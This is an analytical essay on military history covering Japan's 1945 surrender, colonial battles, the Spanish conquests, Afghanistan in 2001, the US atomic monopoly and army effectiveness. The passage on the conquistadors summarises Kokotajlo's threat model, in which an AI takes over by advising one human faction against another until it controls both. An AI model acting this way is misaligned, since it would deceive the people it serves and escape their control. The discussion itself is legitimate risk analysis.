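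At noon on 8 August, word arrived from Sato that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, would see him at 11 p.m. Japanese time. At 4:40 p.m. Togo met the emperor, who said that such a weapon made continuing the war less and less possible, and that he wanted the war to end as soon as possible. That night Suzuki told his cabinet secretary, Hisatsune Sakomizu, to prepare for meetings the next day about ending the war. When Sato met Molotov in Moscow, Molotov handed him a declaration of war.

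Within an hour, Soviet forces were crossing into Manchuria, the part of north-eastern China that Japan had controlled since the early 1930s. They eventually numbered about 1.5 million. Sato's telegram never left Moscow, so the Japanese government learned of the attack from a news agency around 4 a.m. on 9 August.

The Supreme War Council met at 10:30 on the morning of 9 August, and news of the Nagasaki bomb arrived during the discussion. By then even the military members were arguing about the conditions on which Japan might accept the Potsdam Declaration. Suzuki, Togo and Yonai wanted one condition, the survival of the imperial house. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda also wanted no occupation and Japanese control of disarmament and war crimes trials. The council was split three to three, and the cabinet could not agree either. Suzuki took the question to the emperor at a conference that began shortly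 before midnight, and in the early hours of 10 August the emperor chose the single condition.

The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, neither accepted nor rejected that condition. He replied that the emperor's authority would be "subject to" the Allied supreme commander. Japan's leaders split again over this reply. On 14 August American aircraft dropped leaflets that revealed the secret negotiations to the Japanese public. Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, went to him within minutes of seeing one. The emperor summoned a second conference that morning and ordered the government to accept. Hours before the news reached Washington, Truman was considering a third atomic attack, according to the British *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (National Security Archive, 2017).

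That night a group of army officers tried to stop the surrender. They killed the commander of the Imperial Guards Division, used forged orders to occupy the palace grounds, and searched for the recording of the emperor's speech but did not find it. Anami refused to lead a coup and killed himself, and the regional army commander ended the revolt by morning. Radio stations broadcast the speech at noon on 15 August.

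The government then explained its decision in several ways.

| Message | Audience | Atomic bomb | Soviet entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's broadcast, 15 August | The public | Yes | No |
| Suzuki's radio address, 15 August | The public | Yes | Yes |
| Emperor's message, 17 August | Soldiers and sailors | No | Yes |

Historians who attribute the surrender to the bomb quote the first message, and those who attribute it to Soviet entry quote the last. Neither is good evidence of the emperor's own reasons, because officials drafted each to persuade a particular audience. Soldiers who had seen city after city burn, for example, might not have accepted one more bombing as grounds for surrender. An earlier draft of the broadcast also gave the failure of mediation by "a third country" as a reason, but that sentence was cut on 14 August.

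### Did the bomb change the leaders' minds?

The Japanese historian Sadao Asada and Richard Frank both think that the bomb did more than Soviet entry to end the war. Nobody in Tokyo knew about the Soviet attack until the early hours of 9 August, and both rely heavily on what Japan's leaders said before then. Their best evidence is the emperor's conversation with Togo.

Chijiwa, in *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States* (2025), casts doubt on their reading by correcting the time of the emperor's meeting with Togo. A Foreign Ministry history published in 1952 put it in the morning. The emperor's official annals, published in 2014, put it at 4:40 p.m., more than four hours after Sato's telegram about his appointment with Molotov. The emperor and Togo were therefore probably expecting a Soviet answer that night, and the quick end they had in mind may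 have been one arranged by Moscow. The correction matters less for the question of what moved the emperor, since he still gave the new weapon as his reason for hurrying.

The other early statements are less reliable. Kido later said that on 7 August the emperor had offered to end the war whatever happened to him, but Kido's diary for that day does not mention it, and Kido wanted the emperor to look like a peacemaker. Asada also quotes Suzuki as saying on the night of 8 August that he would speak about ending the war because the bomb was now known to be atomic. The source is Sakomizu's 1973 memoir, which contradicts his 1964 memoir on the timing of that night's events. According to Suzuki's biography, he made his final decision only after the Soviet attack.

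Frank argues more convincingly that the bomb ruined Ketsu Go. If the Americans could destroy Japan from the air, they had no need to land on Kyushu, and the army would have nobody to fight. Suzuki said almost exactly this to American interrogators in December 1945. On this account, the bomb worked mainly by denial, meaning that it lowered Japan's chance of getting better terms.

The army did not accept this reasoning. Anami told his colleagues the United States might have more than 100 atomic bombs, but he still predicted heavy American losses in an invasion. Toyoda doubted that the Americans could drop many. Army planners thought the bomb would be hard to use on a battlefield where the two sides were close together. Bombs were indeed scarce, and the Americans did still plan to invade. But the emperor and Suzuki broke the deadlock, and both had less faith in Ketsu Go than the generals did,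 so the army's confidence is only a partial answer to Frank.

Wilson goes too far in concluding that Hiroshima played virtually no role. He is right that the bomb gave Japanese leaders a convenient excuse. Kido said after the war that generals could save face by blaming defeat on science instead of their own mistakes. But the emperor's remarks to Togo came before anyone needed an excuse for surrendering.

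### The end of hope in Moscow

Hasegawa and Wilson give more weight to the Soviet declaration of war. They point out that the Supreme War Council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima but met within about six hours of the news from Manchuria. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because Togo had asked on 8 August for a meeting and Sakomizu was already arranging one for the following day. The Japanese also needed about two days to confirm that the bomb was atomic.

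Togo's telegram of 7 August is stronger evidence. He knew what Truman had said about the bomb, and he responded by pressing harder with the existing policy of seeking Soviet mediation. Only the Soviet attack made that policy impossible. The council had already recognised the importance of Soviet entry at a meeting in June, when it agreed that this would "determine the fate of the Empire".

General Torashiro Kawabe, the deputy chief of the army staff, recorded his reactions to both the Hiroshima bombing and Soviet entry in his diary. On 7 August he wrote that Hiroshima had given him a serious jolt. On 9 August he wrote "The Soviets have finally risen!", admitted that he had misjudged them, and began planning martial law and a military dictatorship. Hasegawa concludes that the second shock was much greater. But Kawabe wanted to keep fighting after both, so his diary is better evidence of alarm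 than of willingness to surrender. When Atsushi Oi, an interviewer for the American occupation headquarters, asked him in 1949 which event had been more decisive, he said he could not give a definite answer. Toyoda, asked a similar question that year, chose Soviet entry.

Frank objects that the Japanese army had already written off Manchuria and that the Soviet navy had few landing craft. He adds that the emperor made his first decision before Tokyo knew how badly the fighting was going. Hasegawa replies that Tokyo didn't need reports from the front to know that the Soviet Union could no longer mediate. His reply is convincing, but it implies that the million and a half Soviet soldiers may have mattered less than the Soviet declaration of war. Chijiwa reaches that conclusion and identifies the Soviet refusal to mediate as the critical point.

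The Soviet army did affect the debate over Byrnes's reply. On 13 August Anami asked for more time to consider it, and Suzuki refused. Suzuki reportedly said that the Soviet Union would soon take Manchuria, Korea and Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, and that Japan should settle while it could still deal with the Americans. The source is a popular history without citations, but the reasoning fits the situation. Conservative Japanese leaders feared that communists would abolish the monarchy, and only two divisions and a brigade defended Hokkaido.

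American leaders had also expected Soviet entry to have a large effect. *Learning from Truman's Decision* quotes General George Marshall's advice that it might be the decisive action pushing Japan into surrender, and Truman's diary entry from July: "Fini Japs when that comes about." Hasegawa's work has since persuaded some historians who once credited the bomb. In Cook's *Why Japan Surrendered*, Richard Rhodes, who wrote a well-known history of the bomb's development, says he is one of them.

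### Blockade, bombing and the failure of Ketsu Go

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study, concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered before 1 November 1945 without either the atomic bombs or Soviet entry. The historian Barton Bernstein later showed that the survey's own interviews did not support this conclusion. Most of the evidence it had collected suggested that the bombs and the Soviet attack were important.

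There is also little evidence that conventional bombing put much pressure on the leaders. Frank found only two recorded references to the bombing campaign by members of the Supreme War Council. One was Suzuki's remark, at the 9–10 August conference, that the people could no longer withstand the air raids. Pape notes that workers stayed in their jobs and that civilians did not press the government to surrender. The historian Kenneth Werrell partly disagrees. He attributes more of the economic damage to the blockade but thinks the fire raids had a strong emotional effect on the emperor and civilian leaders.

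Pape himself thinks Japan's leaders surrendered because they no longer believed they could defend the home islands, and that they would probably have done so at about the same time without any strategic bombing, atomic or conventional. The blockade had deprived the army of supplies. The fall of Okinawa in June had brought American fighters and light bombers within range of Kyushu. Then the rapid Soviet advance against the Japanese army in Manchuria suggested that the army at home would do no better.

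Pape's account explains why Japan was close to surrender, but not so easily why it surrendered when it did. The blockade was already cutting off the country's supplies when an imperial conference approved the Ketsu Go plan in June, and the fall of Okinawa did not change the plan. That leaves the army's collapse in Manchuria to explain the timing, but the emperor could hardly have drawn a lesson from the collapse before he had heard about it. This objection, made by Frank, hurts Pape's case more than Hasegawa's. Pape anticipates it by arguing that the exact date is unimportant, since the puzzle is why Japan surrendered before an invasion at all. The blockade is a strong candidate for answering that broader question, because it had left Japan with no way to recover.

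Yonai gave another reason, which was fear of trouble at home. On 12 August he told an aide that the bombs and the Soviet attack were in a sense gifts from heaven, because Japan could now end the war without his admitting that fear. Four days earlier he had worried about a cut in Tokyo's rice ration. Hunger came largely from the blockade, so Yonai's fear links the slow pressure on the economy to the decision of a man who had a vote on surrender.

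Several scholars now explain the surrender by a combination of causes. Sumio Hatano describes the bomb and Soviet entry as equally important, and Richard Overy's *Rain of Ruin* (2025) treats the surrender as a political process in which the bombs were one pressure among several. Chijiwa warns that anyone who calls both the bomb and Soviet entry necessary has to show that neither would have been enough alone.

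### One shock without the other

In the model above, the leaders fight on until the chance of better terms falls below 20%. Suppose each shock takes 8 percentage points off the original 30%. The leaders keep fighting after the first shock, when the chance is 22%, and surrender after the second, when it is 14%. Whichever shock comes second will look decisive, even though both have the same effect. The order of events in August 1945 is therefore weak evidence that Soviet entry was decisive, and weaker still because the second atomic bomb followed within hours.

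Counterfactuals are a better test, though nobody can run them. The first is Soviet entry without the atomic bomb. Japan's Ketsu Go defense plan would have faced two enemies, mediation would have been impossible, and the blockade and fire raids would have continued. Bernstein considers surrender before November "far more likely than not", and Hasegawa is almost certain of it. Asada replies that Japan might have held out longer. Hasegawa's case is weakest on the army, which still wanted to fight after both bombs and the Soviet attack, and might have been harder to overrule without the bombs as an excuse for surrender.

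If the bombs had fallen but the Soviet Union had stayed neutral, Hasegawa thinks Japan would have gone on waiting for Moscow's answer, even after Nagasaki. That seems right for the first few weeks. But seven more bombs were due before November, and a government losing a city every week or two while Moscow stayed silent might well have stopped waiting. Hasegawa admits he cannot say how many bombs it would have taken. A plain Soviet refusal to help, without an invasion, might also have been enough. If so, the bomb could have ended the war without the Soviet army, but only after Japan had given up hope of Soviet help.

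Both cases still include the blockade, the lost fleet and the ruined cities, so neither shows the effect of one weapon or event alone. A test of the bomb by itself would have to remove these conditions as well.

### The bomb against Japan in 1942

If the United States had possessed two atomic bombs in the spring of 1942, its first problem would have been delivering them. The B-29 had not yet flown, and Japan held the Marianas. The bombers that raided Tokyo from an aircraft carrier that April each carried about 2,000 pounds of bombs, less than a quarter of the weight of the Hiroshima bomb.

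Suppose it had somehow destroyed two Japanese cities anyway. Japan had just conquered Malaya, the Philippines and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and its fleet was undefeated. Its leaders had good reason to think they could keep much of this territory in a negotiated peace. If they put the chance of good terms at 70% and valued those terms at 100 points, as in the 1945 example, surrender would look better only if the harm exceeded 70 points, rather than 30. The bombs would have killed as many people as they did in 1945, but they would probably not have produced a surrender, and certainly not an unconditional one.

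The National Interest's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the New Logic of Nuclear Deterrence* objects to Wilson that the few bombs of 1945 are a poor guide to later arsenals, which had many more weapons, each at least ten times as powerful. An attacker with hundreds of bombs could destroy an enemy's ports, factories and bases, and would depend much less on what the enemy's leaders decided. The United States had nowhere near that many in 1945. Ten bombs by the end of November is between two and three a month, and at that rate it would have taken about two years to hit as many cities as the B-29s had already bombed with ordinary explosives and incendiaries.

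## When one side is far ahead in technology

Most of Biddle's evidence comes from wars between armies whose weapons were close in age. By his measure of weapon age, the gap in the Iraq War of 2003 was twelve years. Tactics that make up for a gap of that size might be useless against a gap of a century. The gaps were much wider in the colonial wars of the nineteenth century and the Spanish conquests in the Americas. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs.

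### Rifles and machine guns against spears

Historians' figures for these battles vary, especially for the African armies.

| Battle | Force with better weapons | Opponents | Its dead | Opponents' dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana, Zululand, 1879 | about 1,800 British and African troops | about 20,000 Zulus | more than 1,300 | at least 1,000 |
| Adwa, Ethiopia, 1896 | about 17,700 Italian and Eritrean troops | about 100,000 Ethiopians | about 6,000 | 4,000–7,000 |
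| Omdurman, Sudan, 1898 | 25,800 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops | 35,000–50,000 Mahdists | fewer than 50 | 11,000–12,000 |

At Omdurman the Mahdists, followers of the religious movement that then ruled Sudan, charged across an open plain in daylight. General Herbert Kitchener's army had modern rifles, machine guns, artillery and gunboats on the Nile. It killed more than 200 Mahdists for each soldier it lost. In Biddle's terms, the attackers exposed almost their whole force to weapons that could kill from more than a kilometre away.

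Kitchener took two and a half years to get those weapons to Omdurman, partly because he had to build a railway across the desert to supply his army. The Mahdist ruler escaped from the battlefield with a large part of his own army and held out for another fourteen months, until a British-led force killed him in a battle in which three of its men died.

At Isandlwana the British had breech-loading rifles and field guns, while most Zulus had spears and some had old muskets. The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had taken much of his force away to look for the Zulu army and had not fortified the camp. The troops he left behind formed a long, thin line, and the Zulus went round both ends and defeated them. Later that day about 150 soldiers with the same rifles held a mission station at Rorke's Drift against 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus from behind walls of biscuit boxes and sacks of maize. They were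 outnumbered about twice as heavily as the troops at Isandlwana, so the barricades and the compact position probably made much of the difference. Britain then sent reinforcements and defeated the Zulu kingdom within six months.

Adwa is a less clear case, because the Ethiopian emperor, Menelik II, had bought large numbers of modern rifles and some artillery from European suppliers, including Italy. Trade can narrow a gap in this way before a war starts. The Italians advanced at night in separate columns with poor maps. The columns lost contact, and Menelik's much larger army defeated them one at a time. Like Britain after Isandlwana, Italy had the industry to try again, but it recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

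### How a few hundred Spaniards conquered two empires

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. Two years later his side captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec Empire's capital of more than 200,000 people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca Empire with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage.

Steel and horses kept the Spanish conquistadors alive in battles against far larger armies. Steel armour stopped most blows from stone-edged weapons, and small groups of cavalry could scatter foot soldiers who had never faced a charge. Guns frightened people but fired slowly, and powder was scarce. Before reading the main histories, Kokotajlo guessed in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that armour had mattered most in Mexico, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns. He gave this order a 20% chance of being right.

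Local allies made up most of the army that conquered Mexico. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies at the final assault, so Spaniards were roughly 1% of his army or less. The allies, above all the city of Tlaxcala, resented Aztec rule. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between two brothers and ruled for years through Inca puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital. The Spaniards did not gain complete control until 1572.

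Kokotajlo uses these conquests as precedents for AI takeover, arguing that an AI would not have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. In his account, the conquistadors had better technology, though not overwhelmingly better, and more experience of this kind of conquest than the people they met. They knew little about the country when they arrived, and they fought among themselves. A moderately superior AI might therefore succeed in a similar way, without any extraordinary new weapon, by advising one human faction against another until it controlled both.

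Kokotajlo also asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico. That seems right, but 500 Spaniards without steel or horses would probably have died in their first battles. The equipment was necessary but not sufficient, like the weapons in the example of the army that needed three improvements to win.

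Several readers objected that disease explains the conquests better. Kokotajlo at first qualified his claim by saying that such takeovers happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the qualification after reading three long histories. His reply is fairly strong for Mexico. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out, it killed his allies as well, and the city's defenders still fought fiercely. Disease probably mattered more in Peru, where an epidemic before Pizarro's arrival helped start the civil war. One critic argued that a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than its population.

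To show that disease was not essential, Kokotajlo adds the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon. But he had better ships and more support from home than Cortés had, and he wanted to hold ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire.

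The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Kokotajlo writes that the conquistadors did not fail many times for each success, but there were serious failures. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. In southern Chile the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for three centuries. Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and one success is enough to support that, but not to estimate how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

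Others dispute his view that the technological gap was modest, since neither empire had iron, horses or guns. If the gap was very large, the conquests are weaker evidence that a slightly superior AI could win. It is also hard to know how much Spanish cunning contributed. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that the Spanish accounts present the conquest as a just war. Cortés, who had acted without authority, had good reason to exaggerate his own part and play down that of his allies.

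Surprise is the hardest advantage to carry over to the present. The Aztecs and Incas had never heard of anyone like the conquistadors. Japan also faced a large technological gap when American warships arrived in 1853, but its leaders knew what European navies had done to China, and the country modernised and kept its independence. Governments today have read warnings about AI takeover, but they might not recognise a takeover in time, especially if it began as useful advice to one side in an ordinary conflict.

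### Precision bombing and local allies in Afghanistan

The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001 to destroy al-Qaeda and remove the Taliban government that sheltered it. Its main ally, the Northern Alliance, had about 15,000 fighters and had been in a stalemate with the Taliban for years. The Taliban had 40,000 to 50,000 troops, including perhaps 10,000 foreigners, some of them from al-Qaeda.

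Two weeks of American air strikes in Afghanistan in 2001 changed little, because the country had few fixed targets. Then small teams of American special forces joined the Northern Alliance's commanders and directed guided bombs onto Taliban positions. The northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif fell on 10 November and Kabul on 13 November. On 6 December the Taliban's leaders fled Kandahar, their last stronghold.

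*Winning With Allies* (Andres, Wills and Griffith 2005) reports that about fifty special forces personnel did what planners had thought would take 50,000 American ground troops. *Airpower, Afghanistan, and the Future of Warfare* (Wills 2006) reports that about 2,000 Alliance fighters, many on horseback, took Mazar-i-Sharif from more than 5,000 Taliban who had tanks and artillery. The two ground armies had hardly changed since the stalemate, so the victory is strong evidence that air power was necessary. The failure of the first two weeks suggests that the teams on the ground were necessary too.

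Biddle (2002), in *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, accepts that the bombing was necessary but denies that it could have won with just any ally. He interviewed 46 American participants and inspected one of the battlefields. He also rejects the idea that the Taliban collapsed because Afghans readily change sides, since most defections came after the Taliban had begun to lose.

His shorter article *Afghanistan and Future Warfare* describes how quickly the Taliban and al-Qaeda adapted to American bombing. In October the Taliban stood on bare ridgelines, and at one village American teams spotted them from more than eight kilometres away. Within days they had begun smearing their vehicles with mud. By 5 November, at the village of Bai Beche, a mostly al-Qaeda force had taken cover in old Soviet trenches and survived more than two days of heavy bombing. It drove back the first cavalry charge,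 and the second succeeded partly by luck, because the horsemen misunderstood a signal and arrived seconds after the bombs, while smoke still hid them.

In December, al-Qaeda fighters used dry valleys to come within 100 to 200 metres of American and allied troops before anyone saw them. The following March, in Operation Anaconda, American forces searched a 100-square-kilometre battlefield with every available sensor but found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before ground troops ran into them.

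The fighting at the Arghestan Bridge near Kandahar came close to being an experiment. On 5 December a group that an American officer called "an armed mob" bunched together in the open as it attacked a dug-in al-Qaeda position. Its attacks failed repeatedly despite American air support. The next day a more skilful Afghan force took over and captured the position, moving from cover to cover while some of its men fired. A day of bombing and fighting may have weakened the defenders, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

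Wills replies that an ally's skill should be judged against what the plan requires, and need not match the enemy's. At Tora Bora, in the mountains near Pakistan, the Americans asked Afghans to clear caves in very difficult terrain, although the Afghans' real enemy, the Taliban, had already fallen. Many al-Qaeda fighters escaped. Wills blames the plan and the Afghans' lack of motivation, and notes that American troops in Operation Anaconda also let much of the enemy force escape. His best example of success elsewhere is northern Iraq in 2003, where special forces and Kurdish militias advanced against larger and better-armed Iraqi units. But an officer he quotes judged the Kurds to be as skilful as the Iraqis and better motivated, and Biddle (2005), in *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare*, expects the method to work under those conditions.

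The Taliban also recovered. *Unbeatable* (2018) attributes their survival partly to their support in Afghan society and their ability to adapt militarily. The technological gap that had removed them from power in two months did not prevent them from retaking Kabul in August 2021.

### Four years of atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945, when it used two against Japan, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In those years the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on much of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The Americans answered the blockade with an airlift.

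One explanation is that the United States had too few bombs to do more. The first joint war plan, in 1946, called for 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012), the country had only nine at the time, and its planners did not know this. They expected to lose up to 35% of the bombers, so in the worst case about six of the nine bombs would have arrived. The stockpile was 13 in mid-1947, about 50 a year later and nearly 300 by June 1950. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) cites a witness who recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true figure in 1947. The estimated requirement at the time was 400 bombs.

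Delivery was just as difficult. The B-29 could not reach Moscow and return without bases in Britain or further east. The B-36 had the range to attack from America, but it was not fully operational until 1951, according to Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*. Crews were also badly trained. Weapons and Warfare describes a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, in which none of the 150 crews completed the mission as directed and few found the city.

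Planners expected the Soviet army to overrun most of western Europe regardless of the bombing. In one plan, 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet allies faced 17 Western ones. In 1949 an official study, the Harmon Report, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. It concluded that the attacks would not break the population's will and might strengthen it. By 1949 the United States could therefore have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union, but it had no plausible way to conquer it quickly.

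American leaders were also unwilling to start such a war. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows that several senior officers wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build a large arsenal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked Truman to consider allowing a first strike. He rejected preventive war and later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In 1950 the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of the Air War College for publicly advocating preventive war. By then the United States had many more bombs and the Soviet Union very few, so American weakness alone does not explain the refusal.

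Inability and unwillingness are hard to separate, because each contributed to the other. The political scientist George Quester, quoted by a reader in the online discussion *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*, noticed that the Americans most afraid of Soviet intentions had reason to delay a threat of war until they had more bombs. The small stockpile was also partly a choice. The United States would have had 20 to 30 bombs by mid-1946 at the production rate planned for the autumn of 1945, two or three a month. Technical problems threatened to close part of the reactor that made its plutonium, so it might not have been able to sustain that rate, but a government set on conquest would have tried much harder to do so.

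The Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, therefore had reason to doubt that the United States could or would carry out an atomic threat. Even American planners had no official decision from Truman on using the bomb until September 1948. The American monopoly shows that having a weapon that no one else has does not automatically make an opponent submit, but it is much weaker evidence about what a ruthless owner with a full arsenal could have achieved.

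### Gaps wider than any on record

In past wars, a large technological lead decided battles in which the weaker side fought in the open, and it let small forces survive among much larger ones. Winning the war also required supply lines, local allies or soldiers to hold the ground, and an enemy without time to adapt. An even larger lead might make these other requirements more or less important.

Someone who extrapolated from past improvements in firepower could expect too much from a better weapon and far too little from a better sensor, as the earlier arithmetic of exposure shows. In that example, the better weapon caused 60 losses in the first round among 1,000 well-hidden soldiers. A perfect weapon would cause only 100, because the other 900 soldiers would be hidden. Something like this limit appeared at Cassino in Italy in 1944, where, as Biddle points out, Allied aircraft dropped 300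 tons of bombs on German positions in a single day and the survivors still stopped the infantry. But with the perfect weapon, a sensor that found every hidden soldier would raise losses from 100 to 1,000.

In past wars, the side with far better weapons also had other advantages. Kitchener had an industrial empire behind him, and the Spaniards had ocean-going ships and decades of experience conquering islands. No case on record shows how much a huge lead in weapons would help someone with no territory, factories or army. It could help much less than Omdurman suggests.

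However, the winners needed some of this support because their technology was limited. The Americans in Afghanistan needed local infantry for tasks that bombs could not do, such as searching a drainage tunnel, and Kitchener needed a railway to keep his soldiers fed. A side with a much larger lead might have machines that could do these jobs. It might also attack too quickly for the defenders to adapt. Ethiopia had years to buy rifles, and al-Qaeda's fighters had weeks to learn how to hide from American aircraft. In an attack lasting only a few hours, defenders would have to rely on what they had already prepared.

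## Why most armies fail to fight as an integrated system

An army under sudden attack has to rely on the skills and habits it has already built up, and most armies have too few to make full use of their equipment. The hard part is getting thousands of people to practise combined arms together and to trust one another under fire. The methods themselves have been in published manuals for about a century, and officers anywhere can read them.

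### Skill that an army loses with its soldiers

Even a single job takes a long time to learn. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that Ukrainian pilots of first-person-view drones need about three months to become minimally effective. American operators of larger drones train for at least a year before flying real missions. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine could not fly them consistently for several more months, during which there were crashes linked to pilot error.

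Casualties can then remove skill faster than schools replace it. Suppose a unit replaces all its losses every month, and veterans and newcomers face the same risk. After a year of fighting, the share of soldiers who have been there throughout is

experienced share = (1 − monthly loss rate)¹²

If a unit loses and replaces 5% of its soldiers each month, 54% of them have at least a year's experience. If it loses and replaces 25% a month, only 3% do. Both units have their full number of soldiers, but the second has almost nobody left to teach the newcomers. In practice, newcomers usually die faster than veterans, so the share of experienced soldiers falls somewhat more slowly than this. German fighter units had a similar problem in 1944, with plenty of new aircraft but few experienced pilots.

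Armies can also lose skill in peacetime. Chinese conscripts serve for two years, so one who needs a year to learn his job does it well for only one more. Lasting skill has to come from non-commissioned officers, the sergeants and corporals who train recruits and lead small groups in battle. *The PLA's Weak Backbone* (Tetreau, 2023) starts from Biddle's theory and examines whether China is struggling to make these soldiers into professionals. Dispersed troops depend on such junior leaders, but outsiders can only estimate how good China's are because the country has not fought a major war since 1979.

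### Rulers who fear their own officers

The habits that make combined arms work also make a coup easier. Tank, infantry and artillery officers who train together come to trust one another, and a brigade commander who can act without orders from the capital can also use the brigade against the government. A ruler who fears a coup can promote officers for loyalty, keep units from exercising together and insist on approving every move, measures that political scientists call coup-proofing.

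Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army*, argues that the threat of a coup explains much of the difference between dictatorships that fight badly and those that fight well. Governments that feel safe at home and have ambitious aims abroad often adopt the practices of effective democracies. Among other cases, the book compares North and South Vietnam from 1963 to 1975. South Vietnamese officers overthrew and killed their president, Ngo Dinh Diem, in November 1963, so his successors had good reason to watch their generals, much more than the communist leaders in the North did. The South collapsed in 1975 despite years of American training and equipment, though cuts in American aid also contributed.

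Iraq offers a cleaner comparison because its army improved under the same ruler. Saddam Hussein purged officers who might have unseated him and replaced them with loyal ones. Yet Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, found that the Iraqi army became quite effective late in its war with Iran, and attributed the improvement to a change in how Saddam saw the threats he faced. In April 1988, Iraq took about two days to recapture the Faw peninsula, which Iran had held for two years. Iraq also used poison gas and Iran was exhausted, so better practices were not the only cause of the victory. But the army's improvement shows that neither culture nor dictatorship had made Iraqi soldiers incapable of fighting well.

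*Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* found that governments that coup-proof their armies are substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after controlling for resources and regime type. A ruler may be making a sensible choice when he weakens his army, accepting a greater risk of defeat to make it less likely that the army will overthrow him, so better advice would not fix the problem.

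China's ruling party controls its army through political commissars, who share command of each unit and have the main say in promotions. This system of control is hard to reconcile with letting a lieutenant change the plan, even if nobody expects a coup.

### Too many decisions for one general

At Liaoyang in Manchuria in 1904, a Japanese army beat a larger and better-armed Russian army defending prepared positions. Grauer, in *How Organization Theorists Help Explain Military Power*, sees no clear Japanese advantage in tactics or soldier quality. He attributes the victory to how the two armies organised command.

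Each Japanese officer directed three subordinates or fewer, and junior officers could decide for themselves how to attack. The Russian commander, Alexei Kuropatkin, formally directed eight and often bypassed them to give orders to the front line. He once personally moved half a battery of artillery. Japanese officers repeatedly found weak points and attacked them while the Russians waited for Kuropatkin's permission to respond. He eventually misjudged the strength of his own forces and ordered a retreat.

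Grauer's command-structure theory holds that large armies in fast-changing battles should give each officer fewer subordinates and let junior officers decide more. Giving each officer fewer subordinates adds levels of command. If each officer directs nine subordinates, orders from the top reach 81 companies in two steps, but if each directs three, they take four. Officers with three subordinates understand those subordinates' situation better, but a company that has to ask the top for permission waits longer. Having fewer subordinates therefore helps only if officers below the top can settle most questions themselves.

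Grauer (2016) sets out the theory at length in *Commanding Military Power*. Bateman (2017), in *Review Essay*, praises the book for letting other scholars check its evidence, which comes from the Russo-Japanese War, the Chinese Civil War and two cases late in the Korean War. Four cases are too few to show how often command structure decides a battle. However, the theory largely avoids the circularity that Biddle's critics objected to, because a researcher can count a general's subordinates before the fighting starts.

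### Soldiers with little reason to fight

Nearly every army that has fought a conventional war since 1800 has contained several ethnic groups, five on average, according to the political scientist Jason Lyall in EGAP's *Q&A with Members*. In *Divided Armies* (2020), Lyall argues that armies fight worse when the state has mistreated some of the groups in them, and that diversity itself is not the problem.

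He measures this with a military inequality coefficient, which combines each group's share of the army with the way the state treated that group before the war. Suppose full inclusion counts as 0, marginalisation as 0.5 and violent repression as 1. An army with 60% of its soldiers from an included group, 30% from a marginalised one and 10% from a repressed one would score

(0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.25

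As the score rises, armies suffer more desertion, defection and lopsided casualties. Mistreated soldiers are less willing to fight, and Reiter adds that inequality reduces trust between units. Commanders who doubt their soldiers' loyalty also organise the army to control them, which makes it less effective, according to a roundtable on the book from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security.

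The Iraqi army of 1991 fits this account. Many of the conscripts who surrendered near the border were Shia Arabs or Kurds, whom Saddam's government had repressed, while Saddam had recruited the Republican Guard for loyalty. But the Guard was also better trained and had suffered less from the bombing, so ethnic inequality may explain only part of the difference in how the two forces fought.

### New methods that threaten old careers

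An army that fights well with its existing weapons may fail to absorb new ones. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial cost and how much organisational change it requires. In the mid-nineteenth century, armies across Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) says the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and concentrate forces quickly.

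The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier but at first valued it mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. Its admirals had made their careers in battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in them and saw that carriers could attack on their own. Even a navy that understands this may fail to put it into practice, as the Soviet Union did after trying for decades to master carrier warfare. Most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to Chavez's review of Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

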